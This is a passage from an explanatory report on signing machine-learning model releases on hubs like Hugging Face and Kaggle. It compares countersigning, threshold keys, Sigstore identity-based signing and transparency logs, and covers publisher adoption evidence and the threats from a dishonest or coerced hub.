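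Each of the first three attacks succeeds against at least one of the single-signature rules, but none succeeds when both the publisher and the platform must sign. A malicious employee with access to Larch's account and key, or a thief who found the password and the key on the same laptop, could still publish a doctored model.

Someone who stole only the password might try to register a new signing key for Larch. The hub could make this harder by notifying Larch and waiting several days before accepting the change. A loader that had saved Larch's old public key would still refuse a model signed with the new one.

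The loader therefore has to get Larch's public key from Larch or from someone independent of the hub. If the hub supplied the key, a dishonest hub could substitute its own key and make both signatures. That hub would then be in much the same position as Apple, which both certifies developers and issues the tickets. Publishers can avoid this by announcing their signing identity on their own websites, as IBM does.

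Getting loaders to require both signatures may be harder than producing the signatures. Apple could build the requirement into macOS, but most hubs don't control the software that loads their models. Hugging Face has more influence because it maintains Transformers, a widely used library for loading and running models. If loaders don't require both signatures by default, an attacker can delete them and the model will still load.

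### Splitting one key between several holders

A two-signature rule works only if the loader enforces it. Threshold signing is stricter because it builds the rule into the signing key. Several parties hold shares of one key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to sign. The user checks the signature against a single public key.

Suppose Larch, the hub and a university archive each hold a share of the signing key, and any two can sign. In a toy example, the secret key is 20 and all results are remainders after division by 97. Someone splits the key by picking a random number, here 7, and giving holder number i the share 20 + 7i. Each holder then multiplies its share by the manifest's hash, here 18.

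| Holder | Number | Share | Share × 18, remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch | 1 | 27 | 1 |
| Hub | 2 | 34 | 30 |
| Archive | 3 | 41 | 59 |

The complete signature should be 20 × 18 = 360, which leaves a remainder of 69. Larch and the hub can compute it from their two results:

2 × 1 − 30 = −28, and adding 97 gives 69.

The hub and the archive would get the same signature:

3 × 30 − 2 × 59 = −28, which again gives 69.

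This works because the shares are points on a straight line, and the secret key is the line's value at zero. Any two shares determine the line, and so the key. A line through a single share can have any value at zero, so its holder learns nothing about the key.

The toy scheme would be useless in practice because the manifest's hash, 18, is public. Anyone could divide the signature by 18 to recover the key, or divide a holder's result by 18 to recover that holder's share. Some real schemes use the same method with points on an elliptic curve, where nobody can feasibly reverse the multiplication, so the shares and the key stay secret. They also let the holders create their shares jointly, so the whole key never exists in one place. If Larch or the hub created the key and handed out the shares, it could secretly keep a copy.

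Threshold signing also helps with lost keys. If Larch lost its share, the hub and the archive could together create new shares for the same public key, and users wouldn't have to change anything. Nobody needs the whole key for this recovery, which answers Google's strongest argument for holding developers' keys, that someone must be able to recover them.

However, Larch gives up its veto. The hub and the archive could sign a doctored model without Larch, and the signature wouldn't show which two holders had made it. Splitting the key between only Larch and the hub, and requiring both shares to sign, would restore the veto, but losing either share would make the key unusable.

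A small lab might do better to hold two of the three shares itself, one on its release computer and one in a bank vault. It would normally sign with the computer's share and the hub's, and use the vault's share if it lost another share or the hub refused to help. Neither the hub alone nor a thief who took only the computer could sign. But because the lab could sign without the hub, the signature would no longer guarantee that the hub had checked the model.

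### The publisher has a key to look after again

With countersigning, developers have to look after their own signing keys, which Play App Signing handles for them. In *The Care and Feeding of Developer ID*, Quinn, of Apple's developer support team, unofficially advises developers to limit who can use the key, back it up and delete stray copies. Storing the key in a hardware token, which prevents anyone from copying it, adds security but is "a bit tricky" to set up. In an organisation, only the main account holder can create the key, and that person often needs technical help.

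Losing a Developer ID key does less harm than losing an Android key once did, because Apple can certify a replacement. A hub could similarly confirm Larch's identity and register a new public key, though Larch would still have to contact users who had saved the old one.

A hub that demanded both signatures immediately would have to turn away most of its models. Apple first required notarization for software signed under new Developer ID certificates, then for all newly built software distributed with a Developer ID. A hub could likewise begin by countersigning only the models that publishers had signed and labeling the rest as unsigned. Companies that wanted stronger protection could set their loaders to require both signatures.

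### The hub can block a legitimate model

In August 2020, Apple mistakenly revoked the certificate of Charlie Monroe, an independent Mac developer, without warning. His customers began seeing warnings that his apps would damage their computers. Apple restored his account almost 24 hours later, after the story had attracted wide attention. It explained that its malware detection system had wrongly flagged one app, Downie 4, which triggered the revocation. *Apple Remote-Kills Long-time Developer’s Apps* (2020) collects accounts of the incident.

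Notarization was supposed to let Apple block a single app, so other developers asked why Apple hadn't blocked only the suspect one. One of them, Mike Zornek, suggested that Apple require two people to approve each revocation and publish a list of blocked developers with the reasons.

A countersigning hub would need similar safeguards, because a mistaken revocation could stop a model that many companies were using. It could revoke individual releases and let each company decide whether a warning should stop models already in use. The hub could also give up the power to revoke, but then it could not block a malicious model quickly. It could still refuse to countersign new releases, but publishers would depend less on any one hub if loaders accepted countersignatures from several.

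### A malware scan can't vouch for the weights

A malware scan is useful for the parts of a model that can run code. Some models still use pickle, an older Python file format whose files can run code when opened. A hub can scan these files for dangerous instructions or refuse the format. It can also make sure that the manifest covers every file, including any scripts.

None of this shows how the model will behave. Apple's scan has missed harmful apps even though malware analysts have decades of experience with harmful code. Scanning weights for backdoors is even less reliable. A backdoor that waits for a trigger may not show its harmful behaviour during the check, much like the fake messaging app that downloaded its malicious script only after launch.

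The hub's countersignature can still confirm that Larch's account submitted the files, that Larch's key had signed them and that the hub found no known malware. The hub should list those checks on the model's page instead of showing a "Safe" badge.

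## The view that the hub should certify the uploader and log each signature

A hub can countersign only what a publisher has already signed, and most publishers don't sign their models. Google's open-source security team worked with Kaggle, a model hub that Google owns, on a prototype that requires no extra work from publishers. The hub confirms which account is uploading, signs the model with a key that lasts minutes, and records the signature in a public log. The certificates and the log come from Sigstore, the open-source project that also maintains the OMS signing tool.

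### What happens during an upload

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) outlines the prototype, and Sigstore's *Threat Model* explains how Sigstore issues certificates. For Larch, the small lab from earlier examples, an upload would go roughly like this:

1. Larch logs in to its hub account and uploads the model with the usual tools.
2. The hub checks that this account may publish in Larch's name. It then creates an identity token, a short statement that the account has logged in, and signs the token with a key of its own.
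3. The hub's software generates a new key pair and sends the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority together with the token.
4. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to Larch's account for about ten minutes. It also enters the certificate in a public log.
5. The hub's software hashes the files, signs the manifest and throws the signing key away.
6. It sends the manifest's hash, the signature and the certificate to a second public log, which returns a receipt with the time.
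7. The hub stores the signature beside the model, checks it and marks the model as signed.

The certificate expires long before most people download the model, so the user's software relies on the receipt. Let M be the manifest, k the short-lived public key, s the signature, t₀ and t₁ the start and end of the certificate's validity, and t the time on the receipt. The software should accept the model only if:

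- the certificate comes from Sigstore's authority and is in the certificate log
- the certificate names the account and the identity provider that the user expects
- Verify(k, M, s) succeeds and the files match M
- t₀ ≤ t ≤ t₁, so the signature existed while the certificate was valid

If Larch's certificate was valid from 14:00 to 14:10 and the log received the signature at 14:01, the signature will still verify years later. A thief who recovered the key at 15:00 could make new signatures with it, but could not get a log receipt dated before 14:10.

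The hub acts here as the identity provider, the organisation that confirms who has logged in. According to Sigstore's *OIDC Usage in Fulcio*, a provider can identify people by username, and the certificate then contains the username joined to the provider's domain. Larch might appear as larch@hub.example. OpenSSF's claim that users no longer have to guess whether a model came from "Meta" or a spoofed account is true only if the hub has checked who runs the Meta account.

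### Who holds which secret

| Secret | Who holds it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Larch's password or upload token | Larch | Until Larch changes or revokes it |
| The key that signs identity tokens | The hub | Until the hub replaces it |
| The identity token for one upload | The hub, which sends it to Sigstore | Until the expiry time written in it |
| The key that signs the model | The hub's signing software, in memory only | Moments, with a certificate that lasts about ten minutes |
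| The key that issues certificates | Sigstore | Until Sigstore replaces it |
| The root keys, which determine which Sigstore keys are valid | Five people from different companies and universities | Until Sigstore rotates them |

Larch has no signing key to lose, back up or publish by accident. When its staff or computers change, it only has to keep control of its hub account. The hub doesn't need a vault with a separate key for each publisher either, and a thief who copied a model-signing key from its memory would have only minutes to use it.

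The hub still has one lasting secret, the key that signs identity tokens for every account on the hub. Sigstore's *New IDP Requirements* makes a secure token-signing key mandatory for every identity provider and recommends a plan for replacing the key if someone steals it. Larch's password matters too, because anyone who has it can get a model signed by uploading one. Sigstore recommends a second login factor but cannot tell from a token whether an account uses one.

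If Larch gave up its username, a stranger could also register it and sign as Larch, so Sigstore requires providers to prevent reuse of identities. The JavaScript registry npm had a similar weakness. According to Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, npm had tied publishing permission to a code repository's name instead of its permanent ID. Since October 2026, npm has cancelled such permissions after 48 hours if nobody has validated them.

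### A certificate that never expired

The ten-minute limit also depends on the software that enforces it. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, published on 3 December 2026, describes a flaw that let anyone with one stolen identity token keep signing indefinitely.

The flaw involved Ed25519, a common signature method in which public keys are points on a curve. A signature consists of a point R and a number S, and the verifier checks that

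S × B = R + h × A

where B is a fixed point, A is the public key and h is a hash that depends on the message. One point on the curve behaves like zero, and Sigstore accepted it as a public key. With that point as A, the term h × A disappears and the message no longer affects the result. Setting S to 0 and R to the zero point then gives a signature that fits every message.

An attacker could obtain a certificate for this key, get a timestamp for the signature within the ten minutes, and attach both to any file later. This was possible because the timestamp covered only the signature, which was the same for every file. Chainguard, a software security company, reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day. The flaw shows that deleting a key doesn't by itself end the ability to sign, but it is only weak evidence against short-lived keys, since long-lived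 keys also depend on correct software.

### How the public log works

When a company signs with a stored key, outsiders can't see how often it has used the key. Sigstore's log gives them a list.

The log uses a Merkle tree, a way of combining many hashes into one. Suppose it has four entries with hashes a, b, c and d. The operator hashes them in pairs to get H(a, b) and H(c, d), then hashes those two results together to get the root. To prove that c is in the log, the operator supplies d and H(a, b). The user's software computes H(c, d), hashes it together with H(a, b) and compares the result with the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log with a billion entries needs about 30 hashes.

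If the operator altered or deleted an old entry, the root would no longer match the one others had saved. Independent monitors check that the log only grows, and compare roots with each other, so the operator can't show one version to Larch and another to its users.

None of this stops anyone from adding a bad entry. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains that a log's strength is that it lets people spot unexpected entries, and that it loses much of its value if nobody looks. Suppose Larch has uploaded three models, but the log contains four signatures under its account. The extra entry holds a hash, a signature and a certificate, but no weights, so Larch can't tell what the fourth model does. But Larch knows it never uploaded a fourth model, so it can warn its users.

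Sigstore's *Security model* leaves this watching to account owners, since the certificate authority does not monitor the log. Sigstore provides a free program for this, rekor-monitor. Trail of Bits, a security company, spent part of 2025 preparing it for production use, and anyone with a GitHub repository can now run it there. The company suggested a hosted service as a next step, where people would enter their identity in a web form and receive alerts. A similar service, GopherWatch, already exists for new versions of packages in the Go programming language.

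A small lab that won't sign its own models seems unlikely to set up a monitor. The prototype makes monitoring even less likely, because signing happens behind the scenes and OpenSSF considers it an advantage that most users never notice the signing. Publishers who don't know that a hub signs in their name have no reason to look for false signatures. The hub could email Larch after every signature, which would help against a thief who had Larch's password. But a dishonest hub could skip the email for a signature it made for itself, so the alerts would have to come from an independent service that reads the log.

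Even then, the alert would come after the signature, and perhaps after the first downloads. The hub could also blame a stolen password, and the main evidence against that explanation would be login records that the hub controls.

### The hub can sign as any uploader

Sigstore describes what an attacker could do after taking over each part of the system. An attacker who takes over one account can sign whatever that account may sign. One who takes over an identity provider can sign for every account in the provider's domain, and one who takes over Sigstore's certificate authority can sign as anybody.

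Usually, the identity provider and the signer are separate. GitHub might confirm a developer's identity while the developer's own software makes the signature. In the Kaggle prototype, the hub does both. It could create a token for Larch while nobody at Larch was logged in, obtain a certificate, sign altered weights and record the signature. Sigstore would issue the certificate automatically because the token was valid, and a user's check would succeed. The hub couldn't do this to IBM, which uses its own login service.

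The hub would at least have to leave a public record, provided users' software rejects any certificate or signature missing from the logs, as Sigstore's rules require. Users who distrust the hub would need to run this check on their own computers, not in the verification notebook that the prototype offers on the hub.

Public logging ensures that everyone can see the same list of signatures, but it doesn't limit Larch's account to one signature per release. Google therefore overstated its case in April 2025 when it claimed that logging makes "split-view attacks" impossible, so that every user gets exactly the same model. A hub could sign the genuine weights and an altered copy, log both, and send the altered copy to one person, whose software would find a valid entry and accept the model. Unlike in Murphy's example, where a government has forty people sent a doctored app, Larch could discover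 the second signature without getting hold of the altered file.

*DiVerify* (2024), a proposal for strengthening Sigstore, would reduce the hub's power more directly. It would make signers prove their identity in several ways and require a minimum number of those checks to succeed. Larch might have to log in to both the hub and GitHub, so the hub could no longer sign as Larch by itself. The prototype added little software overhead. Larch would have to manage a second login, however, and hubs like the Kaggle design because publishers can upload exactly as before.

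### Signing after training or at upload

Google made an early case for signing models in October 2023. It argued that inspecting a model isn't enough to show whether someone has added harmful behaviour, so users need to know where the model came from. If the builder signed a model after training, users could confirm they had the model the builder uploaded. Google wrote that this "discourages model hub owners from swapping models" and would also help if somebody broke into a hub.

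The argument works if the hub can neither use the builder's key nor confirm the builder's identity, because a hub that swapped the weights could not then make a matching signature. In the Kaggle design it could make one, and the only deterrent left would be that somebody might notice the log entry. That risk could still matter to a company with a reputation to protect, because nobody could quietly erase the entry, but it is a much weaker deterrent than a failed check on every user's computer.

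Google also mentioned PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration in which researchers altered a language model to spread a false claim and uploaded it under a name resembling the original maker's. Google expected signatures either to expose such a model or to allow it to be traced to whoever was responsible. If the hub signed every upload automatically, the lookalike account would get a valid signature in its own name. That signature would give investigators a lead, but users would still have to notice the misspelled name.

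In the OpenSSF case study that describes the prototype, Mihai Maruseac, a Google engineer who helps lead the model-signing project, recommends signing a model "when you train it" and verifying it at every use. The prototype signs later than that. Sigstore had already suggested a way to combine the two approaches, in which the training software would normally sign the model and the hub would check that signature on arrival. The hub would sign only models that arrived unsigned.

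This is a sensible fallback, but someone who stole Larch's password could upload altered weights without Larch's signature, and the hub would sign them. Users who expected the identity that Larch uses for training would refuse the model, but users who looked only for a "signed" label would accept it. A hub could prevent this by refusing to sign automatically for any account that had signed its own models. It could also label the two kinds of signature differently, for instance "signed by Larch" and "uploaded from Larch's account".

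A December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, which makes popular image-recognition models and the software to run them, illustrates the difference. Nesbitt describes two batches of malicious software releases. The first came from the project's automated release process and carried valid attestations, which are signed statements of where a package came from. The attackers uploaded the second batch with a leaked password-like token, and it had no attestations, so investigators could tell the two apart.

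A hub that signed everything from a logged-in account would probably have signed both batches under the same name. But signing during the release process did not stop the first batch, because the attackers had got into that process.

### When the publisher's machine signs

The hub can confirm Larch's identity without handling the signing key:

1. Larch's upload program generates a key pair in the memory of Larch's own computer.
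2. Larch logs in to the hub, which gives the program an identity token.
3. The program sends the token and the public key to Sigstore and receives a certificate.
4. The program hashes and signs the files, records the signature in the log and discards the key.
5. Larch uploads the model and signature, and the hub verifies them.

Larch still has no long-lived key. The signature now protects the files during the upload as well as afterwards, so an attacker who had broken into the hub's upload servers, but not its login system, could not alter the weights without invalidating the signature. Publishers would also be more likely to know about the log, since their own program would write to it.

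A dishonest hub could still impersonate Larch by creating another identity token, generating its own key and following the same steps on its own machine. Sigstore couldn't distinguish that token from one issued after a real login. Moving the signing to Larch's computer protects against a fault or break-in at the hub's signing service, but doesn't reduce the hub's power as identity provider.

The remedy is to have someone other than the hub confirm the publisher's identity, as PyPI, the Python package index, does. PyPI's *Security model* explains that the publisher's automated workflow gets an identity token from its own provider, such as GitHub, and uses it to obtain a signing certificate from Sigstore. PyPI receives the signed result. It can refuse to distribute a package, but it can't sign as the publisher's GitHub workflow. On npm, according to Nesbitt, a package published with such a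 signature also gets a statement signed with the registry's own key.

Sigstore also accepts ordinary Google, GitHub and Microsoft accounts, so a lab without IBM's resources can sign this way. If Larch signs with a GitHub account, GitHub could impersonate it, but would also have to get the false model onto the hub or persuade people to download it elsewhere. The hub could deliver a false model but couldn't sign it as Larch's GitHub account. This separation is weaker for someone who signs a Kaggle model with a Google account, because Google owns Kaggle.

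Users have to specify the identity provider as well as the name. If their software accepted either Larch's GitHub identity or its hub identity, the hub could sign with the hub identity.

### What Kaggle and Hugging Face offer in 2026

Neither hub appears to have launched automatic model signing. In a July 2025 case study, OpenSSF wrote that it and its partners had integrated the OMS format into Kaggle, but it also called the work an experiment and described the features of a "prototyped implementation". Three months earlier, Google said it planned to build the signing library into hubs' upload systems.

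There is little sign that users received the result. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), a comparison of five hubs from that September, found no explicit security measures in the documentation for Kaggle's models. In June 2026, Kaggle (2026) released version 1.0.2 of kagglehub, its Python library for uploads and downloads. The documented upload command lets publishers add version notes, choose a licence and exclude files, but it has no signing option, and the download instructions don't mention verification.

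Kaggle could sign on its servers without changing the library, so the documentation doesn't rule out an unannounced trial. But users would gain little from a signature if nobody had told them how to find or check it.

Kaggle would also need Sigstore's approval to act as an identity provider for the public service. Sigstore's list of accepted providers from early 2025 included neither Kaggle nor Hugging Face, but it predates OpenSSF's description of the prototype. Sigstore looks for wide demand, prefers providers that support automated signing, and may remove a provider used for only one certificate every few months. Kaggle should easily meet these conditions, but a small university archive might struggle to.

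In June 2026 Hugging Face introduced trusted publishing, which resembles part of the design. Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) compares it to the systems at npm and PyPI. A publisher's automated workflow on GitHub or another service proves its identity to Hugging Face and receives permission to upload. Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* specifies that this permission lasts one hour and covers one repository, whereas an ordinary access token works until someone revokes it. The publisher can restrict uploads to a particular branch and workflow file.

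This makes a stolen upload credential much less useful, but it does not sign the model. Hugging Face records which workflow made the upload, and users have to trust that record, so someone with a copy from a mirror has nothing new to check. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) also announced accounts for companies' automated systems that month, but not model signing.

A publisher can fill this gap without waiting for Hugging Face. GitHub workflows can get identity tokens for Sigstore with the same permission setting they need for trusted publishing. Larch's workflow could sign the model through Sigstore and then upload the model and signature to Hugging Face, which would take no part in the signing.

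## Would publishers sign if they had to hold the key?

Publishers can already sign models on Hugging Face without the hub's help, either with their own key or through Sigstore. Hubs have little reason to sign for them if a reasonable push would get most publishers to do it themselves, but if nothing would, a hub's signature may be the only one most models get. Most of the evidence on what publishers would do comes from registries of ordinary software, where maintainers have for years been able to choose whether to sign.

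### Four registries in 2023

Schorlemmer and colleagues measured signing from 2015 to 2023 on four registries that treated it very differently. Maven Central, the main registry for Java, has required signatures since 2005. Docker Hub included an optional signing tool in its command-line program. In 2018, PyPI removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing, and in May 2023 it dropped support for signatures. Hugging Face let publishers sign commits and had no stated policy on signing.

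The researchers included only projects with at least five versions, or five commits on Hugging Face. They measured all such projects on three registries and a random sample of about 50,000 on Maven Central. The study is a quasi-experiment because nobody assigned maintainers to registries at random. The comparison shows the effect of a registry's rules only if maintainers are otherwise similar across registries.

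| Registry | Signing policy | Signed in 2023 | Valid, of those signed | Signed and valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Required | 97.1% | 72.9% | 70.8% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| PyPI | Discouraged, then withdrawn | 0.2% | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| Hugging Face | Optional | 0.1% | 23.9% | 0.01% |

On Hugging Face, publishers signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits. Of those signatures, 296 were valid, or about one for every 6,800 commits. The researchers had to rely on the "verified" label on Hugging Face's website, because the hub did not publish its users' public keys and declined to share them. Without the keys, the researchers couldn't find out why the other signatures failed, and users couldn't check the valid ones independently.

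On Maven Central and PyPI, problems with the public key caused more than 99% of the signature failures. On PyPI, the key was missing for 23.4% of signatures and revoked for another 18.5%. On Maven Central, it had expired for 15.0% and was missing for 7.3%. The count is somewhat strict because it includes signatures whose keys expired or were revoked at any time before the study, even if the key was valid when the maintainer used it. But of the Maven artifacts whose keys eventually expired, 16.8% had signatures made after the expiry date.

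Most of these maintainers had made a signature but hadn't kept a usable public key where users could find it. Keeping one there can take years of attention after the release.

### Two readings of the same figures

Supporters of hub signing can argue from the table that most publishers won't sign if the choice is left to them. Where signing was optional, at least 99% of artifacts went unsigned, even on Docker Hub, where the tool made it nearly impossible to sign incorrectly. When Google offered Android developers an optional second signature, 21 of 1.5 million apps used it.

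Schorlemmer and colleagues conclude instead that how much publishers sign depends on what registries ask of them. Signing on PyPI fell after the site stopped encouraging it. On Docker Hub it rose in early 2020, a few months after an update that showed users more about where images came from. News had no visible effect on signing, which did not measurably change on any of the four registries even after the SolarWinds attack of December 2020, one of the largest ever made through a software supplier. The researchers recommend that registries both require signatures and provide a good signing tool. They predict that this would produce many valid signatures, but none of the four registries did both, so the prediction is untested in their data.

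They also found that maintainers were much more likely to sign an artifact if it followed a signed one in the same package. Across the whole period, maintainers signed 2.5% of all artifacts on Docker Hub, but 88.3% of those that followed a signed one. On Hugging Face, the rates were 0.07% and 15.1%. The researchers attribute the difference to the effort of getting started. But it may be due as much to the kind of person who signs at all, in which case getting a reluctant publisher to sign once wouldn't make them sign regularly.

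The second reading is better supported on the narrow question of whether a registry can get its publishers to sign. Maven Central did, and it remained popular. But more than a quarter of its signatures were invalid, as one might expect when people sign because they have to. A hub that required signatures could keep out many invalid ones by checking each signature at upload and rejecting any whose key was missing or expired.

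It is less certain that requiring signatures would work as well for models. Schorlemmer and colleagues warn that Hugging Face has more researchers among its publishers, who have little incentive to follow secure engineering practices. A hub that rejected unsigned models might lose some of them to another hub.

### What happened when signing became the default

In November 2024, PyPI introduced attestations, which a project's automated workflow signs through Sigstore. According to Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024), projects that already used trusted publishing would probably not have to change anything. The standard upload program began to produce attestations automatically.

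*PyPI now supports digital attestations* reported that 20 of the 360 top packages had attestations at launch. A year later, PyPI (2025) reported that 17% of the year's uploads had included one. Just over 20% of file uploads came through trusted publishing, so most of the uploads that could easily have had an attestation did. Under the old system, maintainers signed 1.2% of files between 2015 and 2023.

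Counting uploads overstates how many projects sign, because busy projects upload more often. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) looked instead at the latest release of each package on PyPI, npm and the registries for Rust and Ruby. Only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry, had an attestation or a similar record of the workflow that published them.

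Among active projects the rate is much higher. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found signed provenance, npm's name for such attestations, on 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. But the study included only packages with at least four releases since April 2024, and in one round of sampling across five registries, only 13.7% of the random candidates met that test. The makers of old, unmaintained packages will never sign them, and hubs have many old models too.

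The projects that sign may also be unusually well run. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild packages from their source code and succeeded 16 to 40 percentage points more often with packages that had attestations, even when they ignored the attestations. Less careful projects may not adopt signing as readily.

According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), the company had meant to let trusted publishing spread on npm at its own pace, but attackers weren't waiting, so it began urging projects to adopt it.

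None of these publishers keeps a long-lived signing key, so their example doesn't show that publishers would manage one well. But PyPI doesn't make these signatures, which is evidence that a platform doesn't have to sign for publishers who won't keep keys.

### Signed models since 2023

Nobody appears to have published a comparable count of signed models for 2025 or 2026. The 2023 figure for Hugging Face is now a poor guide because it covers signed commits and predates the OMS format. A count of signed commits would miss a publisher who signed a whole model with the OMS tool.

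The known signers are mostly large companies such as IBM and NVIDIA. In October 2025, *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* (Crouse, 2025) reported IBM's claim that its new models were the first in the world to be both cryptographically signed and certified to ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. NVIDIA had already been signing models for months, so the claim must rest on the combination of signing and certification. Still, IBM would hardly have advertised the signature if most models had one.

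The PyPI approach could work for publishers who release models through an automated workflow, which Hugging Face now supports. It would help less for someone who trains a model on a rented machine and uploads it by hand. More of those people would have signed models if the common training libraries signed each model when saving it, as Sigstore suggests.

### The reasons teams give

*An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024) reports interviews with 18 practitioners at 13 organisations. All 18 said their organisations signed their finished products, so the study describes what makes signing hard for people who already do it.

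Ten of them named key management, by far the most common complaint. One said earlier teams' signing had been of little use because of how they handled the private key and made the public key available. This is consistent with the failures on Maven Central and PyPI. Six mentioned trouble fitting signing tools to existing systems, and five mentioned a lack of expertise. One described the considerable engineering work needed to sign hundreds of container images a day. Two said managers gave engineers little incentive to spend time on signing, and another said customers showed little interest in it.

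A participant at an internet company said the company signed its code largely because platforms would otherwise block its software. Government orders and industry standards, by contrast, had mostly led organisations to adopt other measures, such as lists of the components in their software.

These were security specialists, and most people who publish models are not. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face. Its questions about obstacles concerned documentation, but the answers may also bear on signing. Time pressure always or often kept 64% from documenting a model fully, while worries about competitors did so for only 13%. Only 22% fully documented more than four-fifths of their models. About 7% of those invited took part, and they may well be more conscientious than the rest.

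A publisher who is too busy to describe a model is unlikely to guard a signing key for ten years. They might accept a signature that required no effort from them, whether the hub made it, as in Kaggle's prototype, or their own upload program did.

### Do users check?

People who use signed software mostly don't check the signatures. Only three of the 18 practitioners interviewed in *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* reported checking signatures on other people's software at all, although all 18 worked in security or for companies that sell it. One said that everybody on the team signed their code changes but nobody really verified the signatures. Another, whose company signs the container images it sells, knew of no customer who checked the signatures.

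People who reuse models rely on other evidence. Ajibode and colleagues also surveyed 95 developers whose software uses models from Hugging Face. To verify a model's base model, 40% used the hub's own labels and model pages, 35% used academic papers and 24% used the maker's reputation. Fifteen per cent audited the model by hand or inspected its weights. The labels, model pages, papers and reputation would all look the same if somebody had replaced the weights without changing the page.

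Developers also tend to keep their tools' default settings. Nguyen and colleagues saw developers rely on permissive defaults or switch off available protections. They found no check of a model's origin in any of the common patterns of code that used flagged models. One flagged model, a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, appeared in 449 code repositories.

Checking a signed model is still tedious, and the model works just as well for developers who skip it. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* tells users of Granite 4.2 and earlier models to run three Git commands, confirm that no file has changed, install the signing tool, and run it with the signer identity they expect.

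Signatures can help people who never check them, if somebody else does. In *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, Martin-Jones credits attestations with helping investigators during and after the Ultralytics attack. But this help usually comes after some users have installed the bad version.

### What automatic checking costs

Since November 2025, the JavaScript package manager pnpm has had an optional setting that blocks a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories with the setting turned on.

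In tests with the setting on, 1.6% of the most popular packages and 7.6% of recently updated ones failed to install. One release caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages. It was a genuine security fix for an old version of semver, a widely used tool for comparing version numbers, but the check blocked it because a maintainer had published it by hand in 2023 without provenance. Of the repositories that used the setting, 37% had made exceptions to it.

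Santos-Grueiro also tested the rule on 41 malicious releases from 12 past attacks that used stolen credentials. It flagged 17, including both malicious versions of Axios, the library whose compromise led OpenAI to replace its Mac signing certificate. Most of the releases it missed belonged to packages that had never had provenance, so there was nothing to compare them with. The attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding evidence of their own. Refusing any release less than a day old would have blocked 36 of the 41.

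Model loaders that remembered signers would have a similar problem with false alarms. Comparing signing identities exactly raised an alert for 75.8% of packages with at least two releases signed through Sigstore, largely because the certificate names the branch or version tag that the workflow ran from. Ignoring the branch or tag reduced the share to 13.9%.

### Would hub signing get more people to check?

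*Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (2024) argues that signing loses much of its value unless most of an ecosystem does it. A loader that refused unsigned models today would refuse nearly everything on Hugging Face, so it would be an impractical default. If the hub signed every upload, users could treat a missing signature as a warning. The identity on the signature could also stay the same across releases, which would spare users most of the false alarms. This is the best argument for hub signing from the evidence on users.

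However, signing every model doesn't make anyone check the signatures. NVIDIA signs every model in its catalog, but its NIM software automatically compares only checksums and leaves customers to verify the signatures. Somebody would have to build signature verification into the loader and turn it on.

The malicious Axios releases lacked the evidence that the maintainers' own workflow normally left, which let pnpm's rule catch them. A signature on every upload would also remove that clue, because malicious uploads would be signed too.

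## What a dishonest or coerced hub could do

A hub that holds the signing keys could alter a model and sign the altered copy. Substitution means delivering other weights as if they were the ones the publisher released. In a targeted substitution, only chosen users get the altered weights, and everyone else gets the real ones. The hub could identify the chosen users by the account, access token or internet address requesting the download.

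A hub would rarely have a business reason to do this, but a rogue employee might do it for money, or a government might order it, as in Murphy's example of the messaging app.

### Five arrangements against five threats

The table below assumes that the user's software rejects any model whose signature is missing or wrong, and that the user learned whose signature to expect from somewhere other than the hub. With a countersignature, the software requires both signatures. With identity-based signing, the hub confirms the publisher's identity and makes the signature, as in the Kaggle prototype, and the software requires an entry in the public log.

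- "Prevented" means that the software refuses the altered model.
- "Discoverable" means that the software accepts it, but the publisher can find out without the victim's help, by looking at its own model on the hub or by reading the log.
- "Unaffected" means that the software accepts it and the publisher has nothing to find.

| Threat | Publisher-held key | Platform-held key | Catalog key | Countersignature | Identity-based, signed by the hub |
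|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tampers with a mirror | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Someone hijacks the uploader's account | Prevented | Discoverable | Discoverable | Prevented | Discoverable |
| The hub substitutes weights for everyone | Prevented | Discoverable | Discoverable, unless the catalog converts models | Prevented | Discoverable |
| The hub substitutes weights for one target | Prevented | Unaffected | Unaffected | Prevented | Discoverable |
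| Someone steals the publisher's key | Unaffected | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |

A publisher-held key gives the least protection against key theft. A thief with Larch's key can sign a doctored model and offer it on a mirror, where Larch may never see it. Larch could make the forgery discoverable by logging its signatures and telling users to accept only logged ones. The other single-signature arrangements prevent this attack only because Larch has no lasting key to steal, so a thief would go after the hub's keys instead.

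Targeted substitution is discoverable under identity-based signing because the altered copy needs its own log entry, even if only one person receives it. With a platform-held or catalog key, the hub can sign the altered copy in private. Larch could then download its own model every day without detecting the substitution, because the hub can keep sending it the true file.

A catalog that converts models is harder to check even when it sends everyone the same file, because Larch would have to repeat the conversion.

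A platform-held key protects better against a hijacked account than the table suggests if the platform also requires an upload key, as Google Play does.

Countersigning prevents each of the five attacks on its own, but not every combination of them. A government that had seized Larch's laptop and could give orders to the hub could get both signatures. The hub can also send a user an old release with a known weakness, because Larch did sign it.

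Few users meet the table's assumptions today, so in practice a hub could often just leave out Larch's signature.

### What a hub's signature adds to an encrypted download

Unlike an encrypted connection, the hub's signature still protects copies after they have left the hub. It gives no protection against the hub itself.

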